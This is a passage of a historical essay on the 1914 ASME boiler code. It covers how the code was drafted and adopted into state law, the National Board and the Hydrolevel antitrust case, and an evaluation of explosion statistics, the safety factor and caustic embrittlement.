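According to ASME, Meier was president of both the society and the Heine boiler company in 1911, when he proposed that the society write a code itself. It appointed a committee of eight on September 15. The chairman, John Stevens, was a consulting engineer who had sat on the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules. William Boehm was an insurance engineer. Rolla Carpenter and Edward Miller were professors, and Miller had tested the metal from the Morewood Lake boiler. Charles Huston produced steel, and Richard Hammond, H. C. Meinholtz and Meier made boilers. Half the members earned their living by making boilers or boiler steel. Meier and Meinholtz died before the committee finished its work.

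Seventeen advisers approved the rules unanimously. The reprint by the California Industrial Accident Commission gives the interest each one represented:

| Interest | Advisers |
|---|---|
| Makers' associations, or particular types of boiler | 8 |
| Railways | 4 |
| Boiler users | 2 |
| Boiler insurance | 1 |
| Engineering education | 1 |
| Consulting engineers | 1 |

No adviser represented the firemen and engineers who worked beside the boilers, or the state and city inspectors who would have to apply the rules.

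Makers could change the draft directly, as they did with the steel specification. The committee expected further changes and asked ASME to appoint a permanent successor that would meet at least once every two years and hear all interested parties.

### The case against the code

Some engineers and company officials thought the code too complicated or too intrusive, and some boilermakers opposed any limit on steam pressure. The angriest opponent was John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes a 1914 letter in which he protested against the society's support for "the propaganda for state control of boiler design". He also accused ASME of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company and others. The article wrongly credits ASME with setting up the Massachusetts board, so it is not wholly reliable on the period,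 but ASME had little reason to invent an attack on itself.

Parker's objection to state control has some merit. A rule that specifies the plates, rivets and joints also limits which boilers people can sell. An inventor with a stronger boiler of an unfamiliar kind might have to persuade a committee that included his competitors. California's draft orders offered a way around the detailed rules by letting the builder of a special type of boiler send drawings and specifications to the state for approval. That helped with new designs, but it gave officials the control that Parker objected to.

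Railway managers wanted different inspection rules from those for stationary boilers. They had a good practical argument, because a locomotive could cross several states in a day and already came under federal law. Congress had passed the Locomotive Boiler Inspection Act in February 1911, seven months before ASME appointed its committee. The published code covered only stationary boilers, and California exempted locomotives that ran between states.

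The railways had a much weaker case for policing themselves. Boiler Maker and Plate Fabricator (1937) printed a report by the federal chief inspector, John Hall, on his bureau's first twenty-five years. In its first year, the bureau's inspectors ordered 3,377 locomotives out of service for repairs. They had the pressure lowered on 699 others to restore a proper safety factor, and had seams reinforced on another 327. The railways retired 698 more.

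Congress later extended the law from the boiler to the whole locomotive. The new rules almost exactly copied ones that more than 170 railways had certified as already in force. Yet Hall said that railway staff had routinely put off repairs until a convenient time, with remarks such as "That's good enough". He was praising his own bureau, but his inspectors stopped so many locomotives that it is hard to believe the railways had been following their own rules.

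### From private document to law

California is an example of how the code became binding. In 1913 the legislature told the Industrial Accident Commission to write safety standards for some twenty industries. Following Wisconsin's approach, the statute left the details to the commission, so officials could change a rivet rule without a vote of the legislature. The commission then asked committees in San Francisco and Los Angeles to draft orders for boilers. Their members came from boilermakers, insurers, large users such as Standard Oil, city governments and the unions that ASME's committee had left out.

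Order 420 of California's draft safety orders made the 1914 code "a part of these Orders". The orders took effect on January 1, 1917, after public hearings in the fall of 1916. From then on, violating the rules that ASME's volunteers had written meant violating a state safety order in California. The state at first printed the whole code in its own booklet. From 1925 it only referred to the code, so anyone who wanted to read the law on power boilers had to buy a special edition for $1.30 plus postage.

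Cook says the hearings led to few changes once the drafters had explained the orders. One change raised the exemption limit for small low-pressure boilers from eight horsepower in the draft to twelve in the final orders.

Other states used the ASME code in different ways. Wisconsin adopted its own code in December 1914, then amended it in November 1915 to bring it closer to ASME's, according to the Wisconsin Industrial Commission. New York put much of the ASME text into its own regulations. A Maryland law, printed in the Maryland State Archives' *The Annotated Code of the Public General Laws of Maryland, 1939*, required the state's rules to conform "as nearly as possible" to the ASME code.

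States adopted the code slowly. A table of rules in force in 1921, reproduced by Cook, shows seven states using the ASME code for new boilers: California, Missouri, New Jersey, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The table may leave some states out, so seven is a minimum. Detroit also used the code, while Massachusetts still had its own rules. By 1982 the count was 46 states, and in October 2024 ASME put it at 49, though some had adopted only parts of the code, which had grown to 28 books. Alabama did not pass its boiler law until 2000, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *NB-370, National Board Synopsis*.

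### Which safety factor for an old boiler?

For new boilers, all seven states, Detroit and Massachusetts used a safety factor of five. They disagreed about boilers already in service. The table below takes the 1921 factors for lap-joint boilers and applies them to an 18-year-old boiler with a calculated bursting pressure of 450 psi:

| Jurisdiction | Factor, up to 5 years old | Factor, over 15 and up to 20 years | Working pressure of the 18-year-old boiler, psi |
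|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, Ohio, Wisconsin | 4.5 | 4.5 | 100 |
| California, New York | 4.5 | 5 | 90 |
| Massachusetts | 5 | 5.75 | 78 |
| British Columbia | 6 | 6 | 75 |

The same boiler could lawfully carry a third more pressure in Missouri than in British Columbia. The limits differed because regulators made different decisions about how far they could lower the allowed pressure for owners who had bought their boilers lawfully.

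California's rule became slightly stricter. Its 1916 draft would have allowed a factor of 4.25 on lap-joint boilers up to five years old, but the 1921 table gives 4.5. Massachusetts, where the Brockton and Lynn explosions had happened, had the strictest scale of any state in the table.

In 1925 California defined a boiler's age as the time it had spent under steam, rather than the time since it was built. This made sense for wear, which comes with use, but was more doubtful for lap cracks, because a spare boiler like the one at Brockton could strain its seams often even if it spent few hours under steam.

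### The chain of enforcement

An inspector cannot check everything on a finished boiler, so enforcement had to begin at the steel mill and continue for as long as the boiler ran.

1. **The mill.** The steelmaker analyzed each melt and gave the buyer a copy of the results. The buyer's inspector could enter the works at any time while his order was in production. The buyer could also analyze the broken test samples himself and reject a plate that failed.
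2. **The boiler shop.** An inspector examined the boiler before anyone installed it. In California he had to hold a certificate of competency, which the state issued after an examination and could revoke.
3. **The stamp.** The builder applied the code stamp, and California's inspector added a stamp of his own.
4. **The data report.** The builder recorded the materials, dimensions and date of manufacture on a form. He and the inspector both signed it.
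5. **Registration.** The builder filed the report, so that an official in another state could look up a boiler he had never seen.
6. **Periodic inspection.** California required an inspection inside and out every year, with up to fourteen months allowed between visits when necessary.
7. **The certificate.** The inspector stated the pressure allowed for the next year, and the owner had to post the certificate under glass in the boiler room. No one could lawfully run the boiler above that pressure.

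At each step, someone had a reason to check the step before. A builder who accepted bad plate risked failing the shop inspection, and an inspector who signed a false report could be identified by his signature. The last step, certification, made the others enforceable because an owner could not use a boiler without a certificate.

Insurers did much of the inspecting. California excused a boiler from state inspection if an authorized insurer inspected it regularly and sent the state a report within 21 days. An insurer that refused or canceled a policy had to tell the state at once and give its reasons. This closed a gap in the older system, which had let an owner keep running a boiler after his insurer dropped him.

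The weakest part of California's scheme was an exemption for companies that employed their own inspectors. Such an inspector needed a state certificate, but he inspected his own employer's boilers, and the state annulled his certificate when he left the job. He could get it back without another examination only if someone hired him as an inspector within a year. He therefore had good reason not to condemn an expensive boiler. The draft orders also exempted boilers that farmers used only for agriculture, but that exemption was gone by 1925.

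Locomotives show how much regular inspection could achieve when inspectors had the power to take a machine out of service. In 1923 federal inspectors found defects in 65 percent of the steam locomotives they examined and ordered 7,075 out of service. By 1936 those figures had fallen to 12 percent and 852.

### The National Board

Each state could still insist on its own inspector under a shared code, so the problem of the twenty-two stamps remained. On December 2, 1919, Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, met his counterparts from other places to plan a joint organization, which became the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Myers described it as the enforcement body of ASME's committee and gave its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

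Cook lists the first members as six cities, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, and eight states: California, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island. Massachusetts and New York are not on the list. The members held their first joint meeting with ASME in Detroit in 1921.

The Board examined inspectors and gave commissions to those who passed. When a commissioned inspector approved a boiler in an Ohio shop, officials in California could rely on his signature without sending anyone to look. In 1925, California began requiring a score of at least 75 percent on the Board's examination for its own certificates.

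Builders sent the Board their data reports and paid a fee based on each boiler's size, from 25 cents for the smallest to $3 for those above 500 horsepower. A 72-inch boiler with 1,500 square feet of heated surface counted as 150 horsepower and cost a dollar to register. By 1924, according to Brennan, builders had put the Board's stamp on 20,000 boilers. Seventy-five builders could register boilers, and 338 inspectors held commissions.

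### Interpretations

The code could not anticipate every boiler, so makers and inspectors wrote to ASME to ask what a paragraph meant. ASME's answers, called interpretations, could settle matters the original committee had never considered. ASME also issues "code cases", which permit materials and methods that the existing rules do not cover. The society could use these rulings to adapt the code between editions.

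Some states gave the answers legal weight in advance. Maryland's statute required its officials to follow the code "as nearly as possible," together with the "amendments and interpretations" that ASME's council approved. Officials had a little room to disagree, but a private body could change what Maryland's rules were supposed to require without any vote in Maryland.

Maine tried to keep some control. One bill in the Maine Legislature created a five-member board with seats for boiler users and boilermakers. A later bill followed ASME's interpretations, as Maryland had, but delayed new rules, which gave makers time to adapt and opponents time to object. The wait was 90 days, or six months for changes that raised the standard for building new boilers.

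### Did large makers shut out small ones?

A large firm can gain from an expensive rule if the rule costs its small rivals more. Parker made roughly this accusation, and the committee's make-up lends it some support. David Jacobus, who advised on water-tube boilers, worked for Babcock & Wilcox, the largest name in that trade. *The Test of Time* (Becker, 2019), a company presentation, celebrates his part in the code. Paragraph 333, on where to put the stamp, names Babcock & Wilcox, Heine and several other makes, and leaves new designs to a general clause at the end. That paragraph harmed nobody, but it suggests that the committee had those makers' products in mind.

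The lap-joint rule is a better test. If punched holes were the main cause of the cracks, as Jim Templin argued with the help of Bruce Babcock's research, the committee could have required drilled or reamed holes without restricting lap joints. It restricted both punched holes and lap joints, so makers of sound lap-joint boilers lost business. But given the Sydney measurements, safety is enough to explain the rule, and the exception for small shells protected many makers of small boilers from that loss.

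Makers in the West feared that adopting the code would let eastern firms dominate their market. Cook, drawing on articles by California officials, reports that California's leading maker built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and at 30 percent lower cost. But the officials were defending their own decision, and those three years included a wartime boom. The leading maker's success is also weak evidence of how small shops fared, since it might have caused some to close. Settling the question would require counting the small makers before and after each state adopted the code.

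The surviving accounts tend to favor the code's supporters. Ferguson (1987), in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession*, knew of only one history of codes and standards that was critical rather than promotional or ceremonial. The available evidence shows that large makers influenced the code, but the charge that they used it to drive out small ones remains unproven.

### The Hydrolevel case

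Half a century later, a manufacturer did use an interpretation of the code against a smaller rival. McDonnell & Miller had for decades dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs, which stop the fuel when the water in a heating boiler falls too far. In the mid-1960s the Hydrolevel Corporation began selling a cutoff with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

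John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee on heating boilers. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at the Hartford insurance company. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, the two men helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin as subcommittee chairman, as they normally did, and he answered it.

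Hardin treated his answer as "unofficial" and so avoided showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. It went out on ASME stationery on April 29, 1971, signed by a full-time employee who had no part in judging its content. In it, he condemned cutoffs with a time delay. The code required the device to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. A cutoff with a delay could still meet that rule if the installer mounted it higher to allow for the delay. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

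Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. The subcommittee, which James now chaired, voted to confirm the intent of part of the original answer, and the main committee sent Hydrolevel a similar reply in June. James's role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued ASME, Hartford and ITT, the parent company of McDonnell & Miller, under the antitrust laws. Before the trial it sold everything it owned except the lawsuit, for salvage value. ITT and Hartford settled, but ASME lost before a jury.

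ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had approved what its volunteers did, or if they had acted for its benefit. In 1982 the Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Five justices joined the main opinion, a sixth agreed with the result, and three dissented. The majority held ASME liable because Hardin had "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe he spoke for the society, whatever his motives. It reasoned that if ASME were liable only for abuses it had approved, the society would do best to know as little as possible about its own committees. ASME also objected to treble damages, the antitrust rule that a defendant pays three times the loss, as a punishment, but the Court still upheld its liability.

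A law-review comment, *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability*, interpreted the decision as broadening antitrust law. The decision made a nonprofit society liable for acts it had never authorized, which gave ASME a financial reason to have a second person check interpretations before issuing them. The justices had noted that Hardin worked "without any meaningful safeguards". They did not rule on honest interpretations with reasonable safety grounds, so a committee could still condemn a competitor's dangerous product.

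## Whether the code made explosions rarer

In the late 1880s boiler explosions killed about 290 people a year in the United States. By the 1990s boilers killed about six people a year in all of North America, according to National Board figures that ACHR News reprinted in 2002. The ASME code came between those dates, but so did electric motors, better steel, wider inspection and the scrapping of most small steam engines. It is hard to tell from the surviving counts how much each contributed to the decline.

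### What Hartford counted

The best early figures come from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which listed every explosion it heard of in its monthly magazine, *The Locomotive*. The February 1890 issue gives deaths and injuries for four years. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, gives Hartford's totals for 1880, and Babcock & Wilcox give the number of explosions for 1887.

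| Year | Explosions | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 170 | 259 | 555 |
| 1886 | Not given | 254 | 314 |
| 1887 | 198 | 264 | 388 |
| 1888 | More than 180 | 331 | 505 |
| 1889 | 180 | 304 | 433 |

The last figure for injuries is Hartford's total of 737 killed and injured minus the deaths. ASME gives 159 explosions for 1880 instead of 170 and does not explain the difference.

Hartford relied largely on newspapers and missed some explosions. Its list for December 1889 includes a coal-mine boiler near Alliance, Ohio. A reporter said this boiler had been doing the work of two, "the other having exploded a week ago", but the list has no entry for the other one. Newspapers were more likely to report an explosion that killed someone, so the death totals are probably more complete than the explosion totals.

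Yearly totals also depend on whether boilers or accidents are counted. When several boilers burst together in 1888 or 1889, Hartford counted each one, so its 1889 total was 180 boilers although it numbered its accident reports only up to 170. The difference is small in most years. But Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an insurance paper of about 1916, reports that thirty-six boilers exploded at the same moment at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894. Hartford's method would add 36 to that year's total for this one accident. Deaths also vary widely from year to year. In 1889, a hotel boiler in the city of Hartford and the steamboat Corona on the Mississippi caused 59 of the 304 deaths.

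ASME estimates that about 100,000 boilers were in service in the United States by 1890. If 180 of them exploded in a year, the annual rate was about one in 550, and a boiler in service for twenty years had roughly a 3.5 percent chance of exploding. These figures are rough because 100,000 is a round number and may leave out the locomotives and steamboats that Hartford counted.

The modern casualty figures don't include a count of boilers, so the long-run change is easier to express per person. Explosions killed almost five Americans per million each year in the late 1880s. In the 1990s the figure for North America was about 0.04 per million, even counting deaths from tanks and other pressure vessels that have no fire. This fall of more than a hundredfold is too large to be explained by any plausible error in Hartford's counting.

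What happened in between is less certain. Thomson writes that the accident rate was still rising steeply after 1884, and that explosions happened almost daily by the end of the century. He reproduces a graph from TWI, a British welding research organization, in which the American rate falls to practically zero by about 1970. If the code worked, we would expect a decline over several decades, but better steel or the spread of electric power could have produced the same curve. Yearly totals for the ten years before and after 1914 would be a better test, since a fall that began well before the code could not be due to it.

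### The figure of 1,300 to 1,400 explosions a year

Popular accounts often put American boiler explosions at 1,300 to 1,400 a year around 1910, about seven times Hartford's total for 1887. The number of boilers had grown since then, but the explosion count doesn't match the death figures. In Hartford's figures for 1880, 1887 and 1889, each explosion killed between 1.3 and 1.7 people on average. At that rate, 1,300 to 1,400 explosions would have killed roughly 1,700 to 2,400 people a year. The usual figure for American deaths in 1905, which is unconfirmed, is 383, even though the Brockton disaster happened that year.

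The most likely explanation is a broader definition of "explosion". Someone may well have used the word for a burst tube or a cracked section of a heating boiler, though such failures seldom wreck a building. Modern figures show how much the definition can matter. The National Board recorded over 2,000 boiler and pressure-vessel accidents in every year from 1992 to 2001, with about 13 deaths a year.

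The figure of 1,300 to 1,400 is therefore not a reliable count of violent explosions, and comparing it with a later count of serious explosions would greatly exaggerate what the code achieved.

### How much the safety factor changed

The code set a safety factor of five for new boilers, but American boilers already had factors of three to five. For a boiler that would otherwise have had a factor of four, the rule lowered the working pressure by 20 percent. If the strengths of real boilers follow a bell curve, the difference that could make again depends on how widely they scatter around the average:

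| Average strength divided by working pressure | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Boilers that burst |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 percent | 6 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 30 percent | 4 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 20 percent | 9 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 20 percent | 3 in 100,000 |

Raising the factor from four to five cuts the bursts by about 40 percent in the first pair and by nearly two-thirds in the second. Reducing the scatter from 30 to 20 percent cuts them by a factor of about seventy or more. The scatter percentages are invented, and a bell curve is a poor guide to very rare events, so the table can't be used to estimate what happened. But raising the factor from four to five is very unlikely to explain a hundredfold fall.

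Other parts of the code did reduce the scatter. Mill tests kept weak steel out, and the rules on rivet holes and butt straps removed the seams most likely to crack unseen. If the code saved many lives, these requirements probably contributed more than the safety factor of five.

The safety factor may still have mattered a great deal. In the same calculation, with a scatter of 30 percent, boilers with an average strength of only twice the working pressure would burst about thirteen times as often as boilers with an average of five times. Comparing explosions before and after the code can't show that benefit, because engineers had been using a safety factor long before 1914.

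Hartford's inspections give some indirect evidence that safety margins prevented explosions. By 1888 its inspectors had found 93,022 dangerous defects in 799,582 inspections. Babcock & Wilcox concluded that more than one boiler in nine was dangerous, and thought luck explained why so few exploded. The firm's arithmetic is doubtful, because one boiler could have several defects and Hartford inspected many boilers repeatedly. Still, dangerous defects were clearly far more common than explosions. A margin of three to five explains this better than luck does, because a boiler with such a margin can lose half its strength and still hold. Some of the gap also arose because owners repaired boilers after inspections.

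The code also must have had little effect on the national total of explosions before the mid-1920s, because it took hold slowly. The factor of five applied only to new boilers, and few states had adopted the code by 1921. The 20,000 boilers that carried the National Board's stamp by 1924 equaled only a fifth of the number in service in 1890.

### Workmanship and inspection before the code

Boilers were improving before the code could have affected them. In January 1890 Hartford's inspectors visited 10,693 boilers and found 2,324 cases of defective riveting, 27 percent of all the defects they reported. In all of 1915, according to the Hartford table that Fitch reprints, they found 1,516 cases, less than 1 percent of all defects. Defective riveting's share of the dangerous defects also fell, from about 12 percent to about 1 percent.

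This is the strongest sign that boilermakers had already learned to make better seams. ASME published the code in 1915, so hardly any of the boilers in that year's table could have been built to it. Massachusetts and Ohio already had rules, which may have helped. Some of the fall could also have come from a change in what inspectors called defective, or from the spread of boilers with fewer riveted seams.

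Most of the defects that inspectors found in 1915 had developed while the boilers were in use. Scale and sediment made up 39 percent of them. Inspectors also found 7,958 faulty pressure gauges and 1,489 overloaded safety valves. Rules for building boilers could do little about such defects, but regular inspection could find them.

Fitch wrote that careful inspection lowered insurers' losses, and that spending less on it could raise claims by much more than it saved. He was defending his industry's largest expense, which took about half of all premium income, and he gave no comparison of inspected and uninspected boilers. Falling insurance prices offer his claim some support. Hartford's founders had charged 1 to 1.5 percent of the sum insured each year. By 1913 the average was below 1 percent, and some owners paid less than 0.5 percent. But the sums insured had grown, and thirteen companies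 were competing for the business by the time Fitch wrote, so lower prices don't prove that boilers had become safer.

Locomotives come closer to a natural experiment. Most carried no insurance, the ASME code of 1914 did not cover them, and federal inspection began in 1911. Fitch reported a "noticeable decrease" in their explosions over the previous year or two. Railways could not have replaced most of their engines in so short a time, so inspection and repair are the likely causes. But Fitch gave no numbers, and a drop over a year or two may be chance. The case also does not separate the effect of inspection from that of the safety factor, because federal inspectors had the pressure lowered on hundreds of locomotives to restore a proper factor.

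The most direct test would compare boilers of the same age and use, some built to the code and some not, or compare states that adopted the code early with those that waited. Hartford's summary sorts explosions by industry, and the National Board's ten-year summary sorts accidents by equipment and cause, so neither can be used for such a test. The Morewood Lake explosion happened after Massachusetts had adopted its rules, but the boiler was old, so the case doesn't show how the rules affected new boilers.

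### Fewer boilers and different ones

Even with no change in safety, explosions would have become rarer as steam engines disappeared from small workshops. Scientific American's breakdown for 1880 shows where they happened:

| Type of business or boiler | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Sawmills and other woodworking mills | 47 |
| Paper, flour, pulp and grist mills, and elevators | 19 |
| Railway locomotives and fire engines | 18 |
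| Steamboats, tugs, dredges and dry docks | 15 |
| Portable engines, hoists, threshers and cotton gins | 13 |
| Ironworks, foundries and machine shops | 13 |
| Distilleries, breweries, sugar houses and chemical works | 10 |
| All others | 35 |

Mills, portable engines and farm machinery account for 79 of the 170, or nearly half. Electric motors and internal-combustion engines later replaced most small steam engines in these businesses. Fitch says that sawmills had an especially high rate of explosions, partly because their boilers were poorly maintained. As these businesses scrapped their boilers, the national total would have fallen even if the remaining boilers were no safer.

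Around 1916, Fitch expected electricity to become very important but wrote that it had not yet seriously affected boiler insurance. Electric power may therefore explain little of any fall in explosions before the First World War, but much of the fall after it. The code's influence was also growing in those postwar years, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Power plants were also replacing several boilers with one. Fitch describes a single boiler of 400 to 500 horsepower doing the work of three 125-horsepower boilers. If large and small boilers were equally likely to explode, replacing three with one would cut the number of explosions by two-thirds, though each explosion could do more damage.

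Many of the new large boilers were of the water-tube type, which heats water inside many narrow tubes. Babcock & Wilcox, who made them, quoted the engineer Robert Thurston on their safety. He said a water-tube boiler stored about as much energy, pound for pound, as a plain fire-tube one, but was safer because it held the water in small portions, so a break was likely to stay local. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because water-tube boilers also have drums, and in 1903 seven of them exploded together at a traction company's plant in St. Louis. An accident rate for each type would show how much safer water-tube boilers were. In 1902 the British House of Commons ordered a return with separate rows for water-tube and other boilers, and columns for the estimated number in use and the casualties, according to the UK Parliament record. The order contains the blank form but no figures.

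Scrapping old boilers must also have helped, since rust and hidden cracks grow with time. The code encouraged this by barring old lap-joint boilers from high-pressure service. But age was only part of the danger. In November 1889 a locomotive just out of the Denver shops blew up on its first trip to Trinidad, Colorado.

Thomson credits the long decline in explosions to better operation, steel, welding and crack detection, and to an understanding of how metal breaks. These changes help explain the later part of the decline, which continued while pressures in large power stations rose to about 2,400 psi. His list leaves out the disappearance of small boilers, which reduces the number of explosions but not necessarily the risk from each boiler.

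### Britain without the ASME code

Britain had far fewer deaths from boiler explosions than the United States before ASME wrote its code. Under the *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882*, a boiler's owner or user had to report an explosion to the Board of Trade, a government department, within 24 hours, stating which part failed, what the boiler was for and how many people were hurt. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1890* extended the law to British ships and ended every exemption except those for boilers in the Crown's service and boilers used purely for domestic purposes.

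The Board's report for the year to June 30, 1914, which appears alongside *Explosion from a Cast Iron Evaporator*, counts 68 explosions, 22 deaths and 74 injuries. It also gives averages of 72.8 explosions and 26.3 deaths a year for the 32 years since the first act. The Board held an inquiry into all 68 explosions.

A popular comparison puts deaths from boiler explosions in 1905 at 14 in Britain and 383 in the United States, a ratio of 27 to 1. Both numbers are plausible but unconfirmed. The British figure is about half the long-run average, so 1905 would have been an unusually good year there, while the American figure includes the 58 deaths at Brockton. Averages over several years give a fairer comparison. The United States had about 288 deaths a year from 1886 to 1889, eleven times the British average, or about seven times after adjusting for its larger population. The two averages cover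 different periods, and the countries no doubt had different numbers of boilers per person.

Explosion counts are a much worse basis than deaths for comparing Britain with the United States. British explosions killed about 0.4 people each on average, and American ones about 1.5. British boilers may have failed less violently, but the British figures also include failures that an American newspaper would probably have ignored. For example, the Board published as a boiler explosion an accident on a North Sea crossing in July 1914, when the nuts came off four stays inside a ship's boiler and escaping steam and water scalded two firemen. The boiler stayed in one piece, and the ship reached Harwich on its other boiler.

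Another ship's accident shows that a safety factor does little when steam can't escape. An evaporator, a vessel for making fresh water from seawater, burst near Montevideo and scalded two engineers. Its relief valve was meant to open at about 15 psi, but the steam that heated it came from boilers working at 180 psi. The outlet was closed, and the valve was too small to release all the steam even if it was working. With a safety factor of five at 15 psi, the vessel would have burst at about 75 psi. The Board's surveyor blamed excess pressure and criticized a type of valve that anyone could overload without the chief engineer's knowledge. The Board sold its report for twopence so other engineers could learn from it.

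Fitch explained the much lower number of British deaths by contrasting Britain's more stable laws and working conditions with America's spirit of "hustle" and rapid industrial growth. National character is a weak explanation because it can account for almost any difference between two countries. Earlier inspection is a better one, since Manchester's boiler association started eleven years before Hartford did. Public inquiries may also have helped, although explosions in 1914 were only slightly below the 32-year average. That count may hide a larger fall in the rate per boiler, because the inquiries were extended to ships in 1890 and industry grew.

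The British record therefore counts against the idea that the ASME code was necessary for a low death rate. It doesn't show that boilers don't need a safety factor, because British engineers used one too. Britain hadn't solved the problem by other means either, since official commissioners were still recommending in 1914 that a competent person periodically examine every boiler and test it with water.

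### Accidents since 1992

The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) defines an "incident" as any failure with one of the causes on the Board's reporting form, whether or not it was catastrophic. The Board recorded 2,612 incidents in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. Those totals are more than ten times Hartford's annual counts from the 1880s, but most of the events would not have appeared on Hartford's lists.

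From 1992 to 2001 the Board counted 23,338 accidents, 720 injuries and 127 deaths, according to ACHR News. The most common accidents were among the least deadly:

| Equipment | Accidents | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-heating boilers | 9,588 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Water-heating boilers | 6,928 | 14 | 2 |
| Power boilers | 4,311 | 44 | 10 |
| Pressure vessels without a fire | 2,511 | 64 | 25 |

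Half the deaths came from vessels other than boilers. Deaths were 40 percent higher in the second half of the decade than in the first, but with so few deaths, one bad accident can change the trend. In 2000 the Board recorded the most accidents of any year and the fewest injuries.

The Board attributed 83 percent of the accidents, 69 percent of the injuries and 60 percent of the deaths to human oversight or lack of knowledge. This broad category covers poor maintenance, bad installation and faulty repairs as well as operators' mistakes. It also includes all cases of low water, though a defective control can also let a boiler run dry. About 50 of the 127 deaths fell outside this category.

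The large share of accidents due to human error is what we would expect if construction had improved. Suppose operators cause 100 accidents a year and weak boilers cause another 100. If better construction prevents 80 of the boiler failures, the operators' share rises from 50 to 83 percent, even though they are no more careless than before. The figure is therefore compatible with a very successful code, but anything else that made boilers sounder would have had the same effect.

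Low water was the leading cause of boiler accidents in seven of the ten years, and a higher safety factor gives little protection when low water lets a plate overheat.

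## How fracture was explained and the safety factor reduced since 1909

A higher safety factor also did little to stop a kind of cracking that was common in power plants in central Illinois. In 1895 a plant at De Kalb found cracks running from rivet hole to rivet hole in boiler drums only two years old. It installed new boilers, and they cracked too. A boiler at an ice plant in Champaign exploded in 1899, and another at Bloomington in 1912. The University of Illinois started up a new boiler plant in 1911, and by 1915 the boilers had cracked so badly that it had to replace them.

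### Cracks caused by the water

*Embrittlement in Boilers* (Straub, 1930) describes how the university traced the cause. Boilers built at the same time and sent to other districts gave no trouble, so bad steel and poor workmanship were unlikely explanations. The damaged boilers all used well water that contained sodium bicarbonate but hardly any sulfate. Heat turned the bicarbonate into sodium carbonate, and much of that into sodium hydroxide, or caustic soda.

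The water in the boiler contained too little sodium hydroxide to crack steel. In the laboratory, stressed steel cracked at about 100 grams per liter, far more than any boiler contained. Straub showed how a seam could concentrate the solution. He connected a very narrow tube to a wider one and boiled a salt solution in them. Steam escaped from the narrow tube and left its salt behind, then more solution flowed in. The concentration there rose from 2 grams per liter to more than 150, while the solution in the wide tube stayed as weak as before. The gaps between riveted plates are narrow enough to concentrate boiler water in the same way.

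Cracking also required stress. With a safety factor of about five, the average stress between the rivet holes is 11,000 to 12,000 psi. At the edge of a hole it is nearly three times as high, about 33,000 psi, roughly the stress at which boiler plate begins to stretch permanently. Riveting alone could produce that much stress. Straub forced small rivets into holes in steel samples and left them in hot caustic solution under steam pressure. Three days later, cracks radiated from the holes, although only the rivets had loaded the steel.

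That experiment explains why the safety factor was so little help. Lowering the working pressure reduces the stress from steam but not the stress from a tight rivet. Some boilers designed for 200 psi with a factor of six cracked while running at 150 psi, where the factor was eight. Other boilers, which used different water, had factors below four and did not crack in this way. Many of the cracked boilers carried the code stamp, and steel cut from within an eighth of an inch of a crack could still pass the code's tensile test.

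The evidence from nearly 400 cracked boilers was consistent, but the boilers differed in many ways. A rubber-reclaiming plant provided a cleaner comparison. It cooked old rubber with caustic solution at 150 psi in riveted steel vessels, all of them badly made. The solution stayed caustic in the vessels used for inner tubes, and their seams cracked. Rubber from tire casings quickly turned the caustic into carbonate, and the steel in those vessels stayed sound.

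In 1915 the university began adding sulfuric acid to its well water, which turned the carbonate into harmless sulfate. Fifteen years later it had found no new cracks. In 1925 ASME's boiler committee recommended that boiler water contain at least as much sodium sulfate as alkalinity (measured as sodium carbonate) at pressures up to 150 psi, and two or three times as much at higher pressures. Straub called this a "rule of thumb" drawn from plant records. It was as crude as the factor of five, but it controlled the cause of the cracks, and he knew of no plant that had followed it and still had cracks.

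One objection was that some plants used dangerous water for years without trouble. Straub looked into such a plant, with boilers more than seven years old, and could not explain why they had survived, but six months later they were badly cracked.

Meanwhile, the problem was spreading because more plants were softening their water to prevent scale. They used soda ash or zeolites, minerals that swap the calcium in water for sodium. If the water had little sulfate to begin with, the treatment left it much like Illinois well water. Between January 1925 and January 1930, Straub learned of 25 new cases involving about sixty boilers. Repairs and replacements cost at least $1 million, and one explosion killed a person.

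Schroeder (1936), in *Action of Solutions of Sodium Silicate and Sodium Hydroxide*, still wrote that ordinary corrosion could not explain the attack on stressed steel. By 1943 he and Straub were on the ASME subcommittee for the care of boilers in service. Similar cracks continued to appear. Parsons, in *Metallurgical Examination of Boiler Shell Plate and Broken Rivets*, examined a boiler from the steamship Winnipeg and found the steel's strength satisfactory. Yet cracks had spread through it without stretching the metal, mostly along the boundaries between its crystals. Straub had used that path to identify caustic cracking under a microscope, because ordinary fatigue cracks cut across the crystals.

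### Ships that broke in cold water

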